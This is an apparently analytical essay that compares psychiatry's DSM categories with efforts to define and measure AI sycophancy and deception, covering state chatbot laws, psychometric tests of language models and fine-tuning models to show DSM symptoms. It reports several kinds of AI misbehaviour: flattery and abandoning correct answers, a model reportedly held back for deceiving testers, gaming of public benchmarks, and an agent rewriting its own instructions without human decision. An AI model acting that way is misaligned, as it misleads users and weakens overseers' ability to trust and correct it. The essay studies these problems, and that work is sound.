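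RDoC has not produced diagnoses that clinicians can use, but it did make studies that cross diagnostic boundaries easier to fund. Other researchers took a similar approach. One American consortium tested people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar psychosis, and sorted them by brain activity and cognitive performance into three "biotypes" that did not match the three diagnoses. Insel said in 2017 that about $20 billion of research during his 13 years at the institute had probably not reduced suicide or hospital stays. His remark covered the institute's whole programme, so it is weak evidence against RDoC in particular.

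RDoC's limited success gives defenders of the DSM some support. Researchers free of the official categories did not quickly find a better classification, so insurers and courts cannot have been the only obstacle. But RDoC also began with categories that groups of experts had agreed on, and about ten years is a short time to replace a system in use since 1980.

### The plans for the next DSM

The APA is now planning a successor to DSM-5. In January 2026 it published five papers, which it described as a proposed roadmap (American Psychiatric Association, *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). The main paper is *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026). Bruce Cuthbert, who led RDoC, co-wrote the paper on the manual's structure, *The Future of DSM* (Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026).

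The 17-member committee behind the plans has been working since May 2024. It proposes reorganising the manual and giving more weight to biological markers, patients' circumstances, and how well patients function. Its candidate markers include the psychosis biotypes, scores that add up many small genetic risks, signs of inflammation in some depressed patients, and patterns of brain activity in others. Psychiatric Times' *New Name, New Path for Psychiatry* (2026) reports that the APA also intends to change the "S" in DSM from "statistical" to "scientific".

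The next manual will be "a living document" online, according to WBHM (2026), and the APA has set no strict timetable for it. Online publication would let psychiatrists correct a bad criterion without waiting ten years for a new edition. But if the APA changed the criteria for depression in April, a trial that recruited patients from January to June would include people who had qualified under two different sets of criteria. Researchers could separate the two groups only if the APA kept every version and each patient's record showed which one the clinician had used.

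Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that the plans still do not put validity first. In Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), they argue that adding biomarkers and social context to the manual is premature when nobody has established that most of its diagnoses are real. They blame the lack of progress partly on the people in charge of the 1994 and 2013 editions, who refused to make major changes. They also offer three alternatives:

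- rank the diagnoses by how much evidence supports them, so that clinicians prefer the better-supported ones
- replace the manual with new research criteria based on symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers
- abolish the manual, let clinicians rely on textbooks and research, and have insurers use the World Health Organization's codes

The criticism is only partly fair, since biological markers are one of Ghaemi and Ruffalo's own four validators and the committee wants to give such markers more attention. How much this helps depends on what the APA does with the results. Suppose a test for inflammation predicts which depressed patients respond to a certain drug. If the APA adds the test as a note beside "major depression", treatment may improve but the category will stay the same. If it is willing to split the category when the evidence favours it, as Robins and Guze once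 split schizophrenia, the marker would serve as a validator.

Abolishing the manual would also solve less than Ghaemi and Ruffalo suggest. Insurers would still pay by category, and a committee would still have to decide what each of the World Health Organization's codes meant. Their first proposal, to rank the diagnoses, seems the most practical, because readers would see which ones are weak and no one would lose insurance coverage.

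### What AI companies mean by sycophancy

AI companies have begun to write rules against sycophancy for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had a section on sycophancy by February 2025. Under that section, the facts in a model's answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its position just to agree with the user. A user who asks for criticism should get useful criticism instead of automatic praise.

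Two months later OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, explaining that the model had gone beyond flattery and agreement to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 links sycophancy to engagement and reliance. Claude should not flatter people, or encourage engagement or reliance that is against their real interests, though reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

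The word "sycophancy" therefore now covers, or at least appears beside, harms that need different evidence. A tester can ask the same question in two ways to check whether a model changes its facts, but has to learn something about a person's life to find out whether that person would endorse relying on a chatbot. Neither document gives a number that separates a sycophantic model from an acceptable one. This matters less in a guide to good conduct than in a diagnosis, and either company can revise its document at any time.

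### Three state laws

Legislators have less freedom to revise. In 2026 California enacted two laws that deal with sycophancy or flattery, and New York enacted another. The table gives the main wording, including a definition that California's legislators considered and dropped.

| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119, June version | validating a user's wishes to promote engagement, to the point of impairing autonomy | removed before the final vote |
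| California SB 1119, enacted version | "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | signed 10 September 2026; main duties begin July 2027 |
| California AB 2392 | a tendency "to overly agree with, validate, or flatter a user" in order to optimise engagement | signed 30 September 2026; recommended standards due by January 2028 |
| New York A10379, amended Assembly version | outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety" | law signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January |

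SB 1119 applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. An operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent many chatbot behaviours, including flattering children excessively and claiming to be human. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

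AB 2392 requires California's community colleges and California State University, and asks the University of California, to develop standards for buying AI systems. Under these standards, a system must not "prioritize engagement over factual accuracy by using excessive sycophancy", according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 2392* (2026). The bill's definition of sycophancy counts agreement, validation or flattery only if it is "for the primary purpose of optimizing engagement".

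That condition could exclude much of what researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a company trains a model on users' ratings because it wants helpful answers, and the model learns that people like to be told they are right. When a student says that the First World War began in 1915, the model agrees. This agreement is not clearly meant to optimise engagement, so the company could argue that the model is not sycophantic under the law. Unlike most definitions in DSM-III, this one refers to a cause, so a college applying it will have to find out whether a model agrees and why.

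The New York bill's amended Assembly version defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy". In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several categories in the signed law are broadly worded or undefined. She asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups also called the law unconstitutionally vague. They have an interest in weaker rules, but the Assembly text does not make clear whether a chatbot has put flattery first if it praises a boy's drawing too warmly when his safety is not at stake.

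### Measuring an effect on autonomy

California considered a more ambitious definition but dropped it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in late June. In that version, a chatbot was "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It was "excessively sycophantic" if doing so would probably have a "substantial effect" in undermining "the user's autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

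The second part seems to come from California's privacy law, which already defined a "dark pattern", such as hiding a website's button for refusing tracking, in almost the same words. Attorneys general from 42 states had also told AI companies that sycophantic outputs were dark patterns. But a regulator who can usually inspect a hidden button cannot see a chatbot's effect on a child's choices in the transcript.

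To comply with the June version, an operator would have needed at least three kinds of evidence. Raters could have counted how often the chatbot validated what children wanted. The operator could then have randomly assigned users to more or less validating versions and compared how often each group came back. To find out whether validation impaired users' decisions, the operator would also have had to choose an outcome of those decisions and compare it between the groups.

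Suppose the operator chose regret. It asks teenagers a week later about a decision they discussed with the chatbot, such as leaving a sports team. With the less validating version, 20% regret the decision, and with the more validating one, 26% do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about 770 teenagers in each group:

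(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.74) / 0.06² ≈ 770

The operator would still not know whether six percentage points was a "substantial" effect, since the definition gave no figure. Regret is also a doubtful measure of autonomy, because a girl may regret a choice she made freely or be content with one that a chatbot pushed her into. If the operator already suspected that the more validating version was harmful, testing it on hundreds of children would be hard to justify.

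Experiments of this kind are possible with adults. The committee cites a Stanford study in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. This is good evidence that sycophancy can affect people's decisions, but it leaves open whether sycophancy impairs their autonomy, because an honest friend's advice can also make someone less willing to apologise.

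Legislators removed the definition in August. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records amendments on the 17th and 28th, and the Assembly passed the bill on the 31st. The enacted law keeps the wording about autonomy only in its definition of a dark pattern, and its ban on dark patterns covers the design of safety features and controls rather than what the chatbot tells a child.

The new wording is easier to apply because raters can judge praise from a conversation, though they may still disagree about what is disproportionate. The clause also covers only part of the problem. It probably applies if a 14-year-old shows a chatbot an ordinary poem and the chatbot compares her to Shakespeare. It probably doesn't apply if she insists that her wrong chemistry answer is right and the chatbot gives in without complimenting her. Yet the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues considered abandoning a correct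 answer when a user pushes back more sycophantic than unwarranted praise.

SB 1119 also gives tests an official role. Before releasing a new chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. This requirement sensibly keeps a company from treating a good score on the best-known test as proof that its chatbot is safe. Larger operators must also have independent audits, with the first generally due by January 2029. Auditors check whether a company has followed the law, but not whether the law's categories were well chosen.

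### Holding back a model for deception

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given, and deception in the tests was reportedly part of the reason. OpenAI does not appear to have published the definition of deception it used, or a rate of deception above which it would hold back a model.

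A company can delay a release without a validated definition. If testers find a model misleading them about what it has done, waiting usually does less harm than releasing a deceptive model, and they can study the transcripts in the meantime. The definition matters more when the company decides that the problem is fixed. Suppose the old model deceived testers in 8% of trials and its replacement does so in 2%. The improvement could be real, or the company could have stopped counting misleading omissions as deception. Outsiders could tell the difference only if the company published its rule for counting deception and applied it to both models.

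### Which safeguards have worked

Institutions have good reason to want fixed definitions. A company should be able to find out what conduct will lead to a fine before it releases a chatbot, and a patient should not lose treatment because a committee has just changed a definition. New York's undefined terms give companies little warning, so leaving a term undefined is not obviously better than adopting an imperfect definition. But an institution can fix a definition for its own purposes without making everyone else use it. A prosecutor could apply California's rule on flattery while researchers tested rival definitions of sycophancy, much as clinicians kept using the DSM while the NIMH funded research outside it.

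Versioning has the best record in psychiatry. Each edition of the DSM has a name and a date, so readers can tell which criteria a clinical trial used, and researchers can apply two editions to the same patients and count how many gain or lose a diagnosis. The Supreme Court could require Texas to consult current standards because a current edition existed. But versioning does not make anyone improve a definition, and the criteria for depression have changed little over several editions.

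The manual's appendix for conditions needing further study let researchers use shared criteria for premenstrual dysphoric disorder before the APA accepted it as a diagnosis. But this provisional status works only if other institutions respect it, and American and European regulators treated the same listing very differently.

Psychiatrists have used validators successfully in particular cases, but nobody has required every DSM diagnosis to pass them. The APA set up a scientific committee to review the evidence for proposed changes to DSM-5. Such a review can stop a poorly supported new diagnosis, but if existing diagnoses do not have to pass the same test, it also protects them from replacements with better evidence. A legislature or company that required validators for sycophancy would need to apply them to its existing definition as well as to any replacement.

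No edition of the DSM set a date on which a diagnosis would lapse unless new evidence supported it, so its history can't show how well expiry dates work. With a strict expiry date, a late committee could cause patients to lose insurance cover or children to lose a legal protection. It would be safer to set a review date and keep the old definition in force until the review was complete. For a rule about flattery, reviewers could check whether independent raters agreed on violations and whether chatbots that broke the rule more often did more harm.

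## Where models differ from patients

Psychiatry's checklists raised diagnostic agreement moderately at best, while people came to treat the categories as known diseases and research on their validity lagged behind. The same could happen with definitions of sycophancy and deception, though some differences between models and patients make it less likely and others make it more likely.

### Evidence costs less

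Researchers can rerun a model's conversation with one sentence changed, or train two copies of the model on different data, but a psychiatrist can't have a patient relive a week or grow up again with a different childhood. Researchers can also record the model's internal activity as it answers.

Such studies can also take very little time and money. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires and a set of practical tasks. The 15 open models needed about 58 hours of computing in total, and the other two cost $59.28 to run. By comparison, trained clinicians at seven sites had to interview 592 people for the 1992 test of the structured psychiatric interview.

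Low costs make researchers less likely to neglect validity, but they also make it easier to find effects that aren't there. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that researchers can quickly try many prompts and settings and report only the one that worked. Suppose a researcher tests 20 rewordings of a prompt, none of which affects sycophancy. If the tests are independent and she uses the usual 5% significance level, she has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result.

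Outsiders also can't retrain or look inside a commercial model if its developer keeps the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. The companies that sell the models can gather the evidence most easily, but they may not want to publish it.

### Counterparts of the five validators

Robins and Guze's five kinds of evidence all have rough counterparts for models. The mapping in this table is a proposal, and other researchers might draw it differently.

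| Validator | Counterpart for models | Test for sycophancy | Closest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | The signs occur together across many models | Do models that give in to objections also flatter? | Rehani and colleagues' survey of how users perceive chatbots |
| Laboratory studies | Changing a pattern of internal activity changes the behaviour | Steer the model towards or away from giving in | Steering by Vennemeyer's and Baez's groups |
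| Delimitation from other disorders | Other explanations for the behaviour fail | Rule out ignorance, good arguments and a habit of saying yes | Vennemeyer's use of questions the model could already answer |
| Follow-up | The behaviour persists across topics, wordings and versions | Does giving in about algebra predict giving in about personal advice? | SycEval and ELEPHANT, which ranked Gemini at opposite ends |
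| Family studies | Models with the same training share the behaviour | Train copies of one model differently and compare them | The GPT-4o update, which was not an experiment |

Researchers have made the most progress on laboratory evidence. Steering can change agreement and praise separately, which is evidence against a single internal mechanism for sycophancy. Clinical description has been tested less rigorously, because the instructions Rehani and colleagues used made agreement and flattery rise together.

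Delimiting a disposition from similar ones needs more care than it usually gets. Lin distinguishes sycophancy, agreement with a particular user, from acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with any statement. Some models endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". If a model agrees with one user that remote work raises productivity and with another that it lowers productivity, it might be adapting to each user or acquiescing. To find out, a researcher could present both statements as true-or-false questions without indicating what the user believes. A model that answers "true" to both is acquiescing, since it has no user opinion to match.

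A model whose weights stay fixed doesn't change over time as a patient does, so the equivalent of follow-up is checking whether a disposition persists across situations. The situation seems to matter a good deal, since Anthropic found much more sycophancy in conversations about relationships than in other requests for personal guidance.

The GPT-4o update comes closest to a family study, because the models before and after it shared most of their training. Jeong attributes both the flattery and the abandoned answers to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate satisfaction. If he is right, these behaviours can share a cause in training even though steering can later change some of them separately. But users' complaints don't show how much each behaviour increased, and OpenAI may have changed several things at once.

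A better test would train several copies of one model, half on the ratings of ordinary users and half on the ratings of experts who check the facts. If flattery and giving in both rise only in the first group, they probably share an origin. Comparisons of existing models are harder to interpret because unrelated models may also behave alike. In Jeong's cooperation game, two Claude models cooperated in almost every round, but so did Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, which come from other developers. Llama 3.1 8B and its copy each cooperated in 53% of rounds.

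### Do test scores predict what a model does?

Jung and colleagues show how a test can seem sound until someone compares it with behaviour. They gave models three established questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. To test reliability, they reworded the questions, reversed the order of the answer options, or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table gives the results for five of the models on the racism questionnaire.

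| Model | Same answer after rewording | After reversing the options | After changing the punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 28% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 53% | 97% |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 70% | 64% |

Most models handled rewording about as consistently as a comparison group of 144 people, but reversing the options made answers less consistent. Gemma changed all its answers when the options were reversed and none when only the punctuation was altered, so it would have seemed perfectly reliable if only punctuation had been tested. Gemini changed about a third of its answers under every alteration, which may reflect ordinary randomness between runs.

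There is also some evidence that the questionnaires are valid for models, but it is weak. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do, and two other expected relationships appeared, with correlations of 0.43 and −0.37. Jung and colleagues treat these results as confirmation. However, with 17 models, a correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.78, and several of the models come from the same families.

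The researchers then gave 16 of the models realistic tasks. Each model wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black people who were moving house, and advised on moral dilemmas. Questionnaire scores had negative or only weak positive correlations with behaviour on these tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that appeared less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to appear more prejudiced in the tasks.

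The housing results are the more convincing of the two. Jung and colleagues used an index of seven indicators, such as income and unemployment, to measure how much better the neighbourhoods suggested to white users were. The gap grew with model size, from 0.86 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 for the largest, while larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire. Perhaps larger models have learned more about which answers people approve of and about the neighbourhoods. Gemma 3 1B showed almost no gap, but it may not have learned the differences between neighbourhoods.

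The result for reference letters is doubtful because of how the researchers scored them. They counted words from five lists, one of them made up of "communal" words that supposedly mark stereotypes of women. That list includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her work" adds to the count and "his work" does not. Suppose two otherwise identical letters of 500 words, one about a woman and one about a man, each have 15 possessive pronouns, five object pronouns and five other communal words. The odds of a communal word would be 25/475 for the woman and 10/490 for the man, a ratio of 2.6. If the other four lists showed no difference, each with a ratio of 1, the average would be a sexism score of 1.32. The actual scores ran from 1.42 to 1.75, so grammar could account for much of them. The scores were also fairly stable over five runs, with a reliability of about 0.83 by the published standard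 deviations, but this doesn't show that they measure sexism.

Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about women or race trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not. If so, asking a model about itself may be even less informative than asking patients about themselves. Most tests of sycophancy avoid this problem because they measure what the model does. They still need the comparison Jung and colleagues made between test answers and responses to ordinary requests, since how a model responds to objections in a quiz may not predict how it advises someone about a marriage.

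### How unstable answers can look like a trait

Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological property. Suppose a model always picks the first of two options. A researcher gives it 50 moral dilemmas in which the first option always saves more lives. The model chooses that option every time, and she reports a strong moral preference. If she had reversed the order, she would have reported the opposite preference. In a similar case involving GPT models, one study reported that they had human-like moral preferences, and another found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of them.

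Instability can also hide a real relationship. Random error shrinks correlations according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose giving in and flattery have a true correlation of 0.8 across models, but each test has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.4, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the two behaviours are largely separate. But random error can't turn a positive relationship into a negative one, so it would not explain the housing results.

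Some of the instability comes from using questionnaires written for people. Lin describes a test designed for language models, the Core Sentiment Inventory, which measures whether a model tends to make positive or negative associations with neutral words. Its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models went on to write. A test can therefore predict some of a model's tendencies well, at least when the test closely resembles the behaviour it predicts.

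A harder problem is that developers keep replacing their models. Lin observes that evidence of reliability expires with each new version. Psychiatrists could combine studies from 1980 and 2010 because people had not changed much in between. A laboratory that has to revalidate its tests every few months may well repeat only the quick check that raters agree. That makes it more likely to end up as psychiatry did, with categories that raters apply consistently but that have not been shown to be valid.

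Lin's (2026) remedy, in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, is to match the evidence to the claim. A laboratory that reports only that a model abandoned 12 of 100 correct answers needs little beyond an accurate count. To call the model sycophantic, it should also show that other wordings give similar results, that the signs of sycophancy occur together, and that scores predict related behaviour. Lin adds that researchers should rename or refine a construct that fails its tests, which would directly counter reification. But Lin requires experiments on a model's internal mechanisms only when researchers use the model to explain human thought. This seems too lenient for a developer who needs to know why a model abandons correct answers before she can choose a fix.

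### What is the patient?

Psychiatrists rarely have to decide who the patient is, but a label such as "sycophantic" could apply to a model's weights, to the weights with a particular system prompt (standing instructions that apply throughout a conversation), or to a single conversation. If one company tells a model to be a strict tutor and another tells the same model to keep shoppers happy, the first chatbot may keep its answers when users object while the second changes them, even though their weights are identical.

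Jeong's experiments show how much instructions can matter. He compared play with and without special instructions in five games, and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal).

| Game | Measure | Without instructions | With instructions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game | rounds with cooperation | about 95% | about 20% | 0.75 |
| Poker | hands folded before the first shared cards | 52% | 91% with a cautious strategy | 0.65 |
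| Avalon | average quest of first sabotage | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.58 |
| Codenames | clues linking three or more words | 54% | 76% | 0.35 |
| Chess | drawn games | 56% | 80% | 0.10 |

In the Trust Game, Jeong's instructions to the two copies of Claude Haiku never mentioned defecting, but both mostly defected. He suggests that instructions have the most effect when a game offers few moves, the model has little prior knowledge of it, and the instruction applies directly to the next move. In chess, the instructions had little effect.

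The other player can also affect how a model behaves. Two copies of a larger model, Claude Sonnet, cooperated in every round. Jeong then paired Sonnet, still without instructions, with a copy of Haiku that he had told to be aggressive. Both players defected in 56 rounds and both cooperated in 46. Sonnet never defected first but did retaliate. A rater who saw only those matches might call Sonnet uncooperative, although neither its weights nor its instructions had changed.

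These results show that instructions can reverse a model's usual behaviour, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Jeong ran the experiments mostly on Claude models and only in games, and the small Trust Game experiment did not include neutral instructions for comparison. The order of the last three games in the table also depends on his rescaling.

Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a model as a person or a population. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual, while Lin argues that a model is neither. The choice affects the statistics because repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to tests of different people. If a model gives in on 300 of 1,000 runs of the same prompt, the 95% interval for its rate on that prompt is about 27% to 33%, but the runs provide little information about how it would respond to another prompt.

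Researchers could find out where a tendency comes from by testing the same weights with several system prompts and on several topics. If the model gives in between 8% and 12% of the time under every prompt, the tendency probably comes from the weights. If the rate ranges from 2% to 40% depending on the prompt, a label for "the model" is misleading, and the developer should probably look at the instructions before retraining. Reports that omit how the rate varies make reification more likely, because many configurations share one product name and so look like a single patient.

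### Training a model to meet the criteria

Researchers can also train a model to show the signs on a list. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, did this with criteria from DSM-5. They had a language model write everyday scenarios with healthy responses and unhealthy ones, such as declining a party invitation because "I'll just bring everyone down anyway". They made 1,000 examples for depression and 1,000 for paranoia, then trained copies of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to pick the number of an unhealthy response. A "healthy" copy learned to pick the healthy ones.

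The researchers then measured how much probability each copy gave to symptomatic answers on questionnaires designed for people. The table gives the averages for Qwen, including two control copies, one trained to choose at random and the other to choose negative responses not based on any DSM criteria.

| What the copy learned to choose | Symptomatic answers, depression | Symptomatic answers, paranoia |
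|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 13% | 15% |
| Depressed responses | 88% | 26% |
| Paranoid responses | 23% | 92% |
| Negative responses in general | 82% | 66% |
| Random responses | 32% | 36% |

Training on depression and training on paranoia had clearly different effects. But the copy that had learned depressed responses was hard to distinguish from the one that had learned to be negative in general using the depression questionnaire alone. The paranoia questionnaire did distinguish them, and Robins and Guze's criterion of delimitation from other disorders requires such a distinction.

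The training also changed how the models completed sentences in their own words. After "I feel", the healthy copy of Llama most often wrote "grateful", while the depressed copy tended to write "tired" and "sad". This suggests that the models learned more than how to answer multiple-choice questions. But no clinician checked the examples, and the researchers did not look inside the models or test how long the changes lasted.

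If a model meets the criteria for depression because it was trained on them, this shows that training produced the listed behaviour, but not that the model suffers or has whatever causes depression in people. Kendler's distinction between the signs of a condition and the condition itself applies more strongly here than it does to patients, because training used the list of signs to produce them. The objection is weaker for sycophancy if researchers define it only as behaviour, because a false answer misleads the user whether the model learned to give in by accident or from a researcher's checklist.

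Developers are more likely to train a model to stop showing the signs on a checklist than to start showing them. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of the objections on a public test, and its developer trains it on similar objections until the rate falls to 2%. If the model still gives in to 18% of objections it has never seen, the public test greatly overstates the improvement. A checklist can therefore lose validity because developers use it, unless someone keeps part of the test private.

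The same technique could help researchers validate a checklist. Psychiatrists have no independent way to count a checklist's mistakes, but researchers can build a model with a known tendency to give in, hide it among ordinary models, and see whether raters find it. They could also include a model that is merely polite, as Milano and Marocco included one that was merely negative. Such tests make the psychiatric outcome less likely, although a tendency trained deliberately may look different from one that arose by accident.

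### Changing in response to a label

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people can change them, and that the classification may then have to change too. He called this a looping effect, and one of his main examples was multiple personality disorder. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, patients and therapists learned what a typical case looked like, and patients began to report more personalities than earlier patients had. Clinicians then revised their idea of a typical case, which influenced the next patients.

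Calling an ordinary model sycophantic does not change its weights. The label affects later models mainly through developers, who read test results and train the next version to do better. It can also affect them through training text. Lin warns that a model may recognise questionnaire items from its training data, so its answers may reflect what people have written about the test. Articles about sycophancy could similarly teach later models what a sycophantic reply looks like or how people expect a chatbot to behave.

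An agent that can edit its own instructions is more like Hacking's patients. Jeong describes how Hazel_OC, an agent on the social platform Moltbook, reported rewriting its instructions in response to other users' votes, without any human deciding on the changes. The users were expressing approval rather than diagnosing the agent, and the evidence is the agent's own account. But if users had voted down replies they considered sycophantic, the agent might have learned to avoid whatever they meant by the word.

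Looping may be faster in models than in people because a developer can respond to a new test within months. An old definition is therefore more likely to stop fitting the behaviour it was meant to describe. However, researchers can study the change more directly than psychiatrists, who can't go back and ask the patients of 1975 today's questions. If a developer keeps the weights of an old model, researchers can give the old and new versions the same tests, including some written after both were trained, to see whether the tendency to please users has weakened or only the signs on the original list have.
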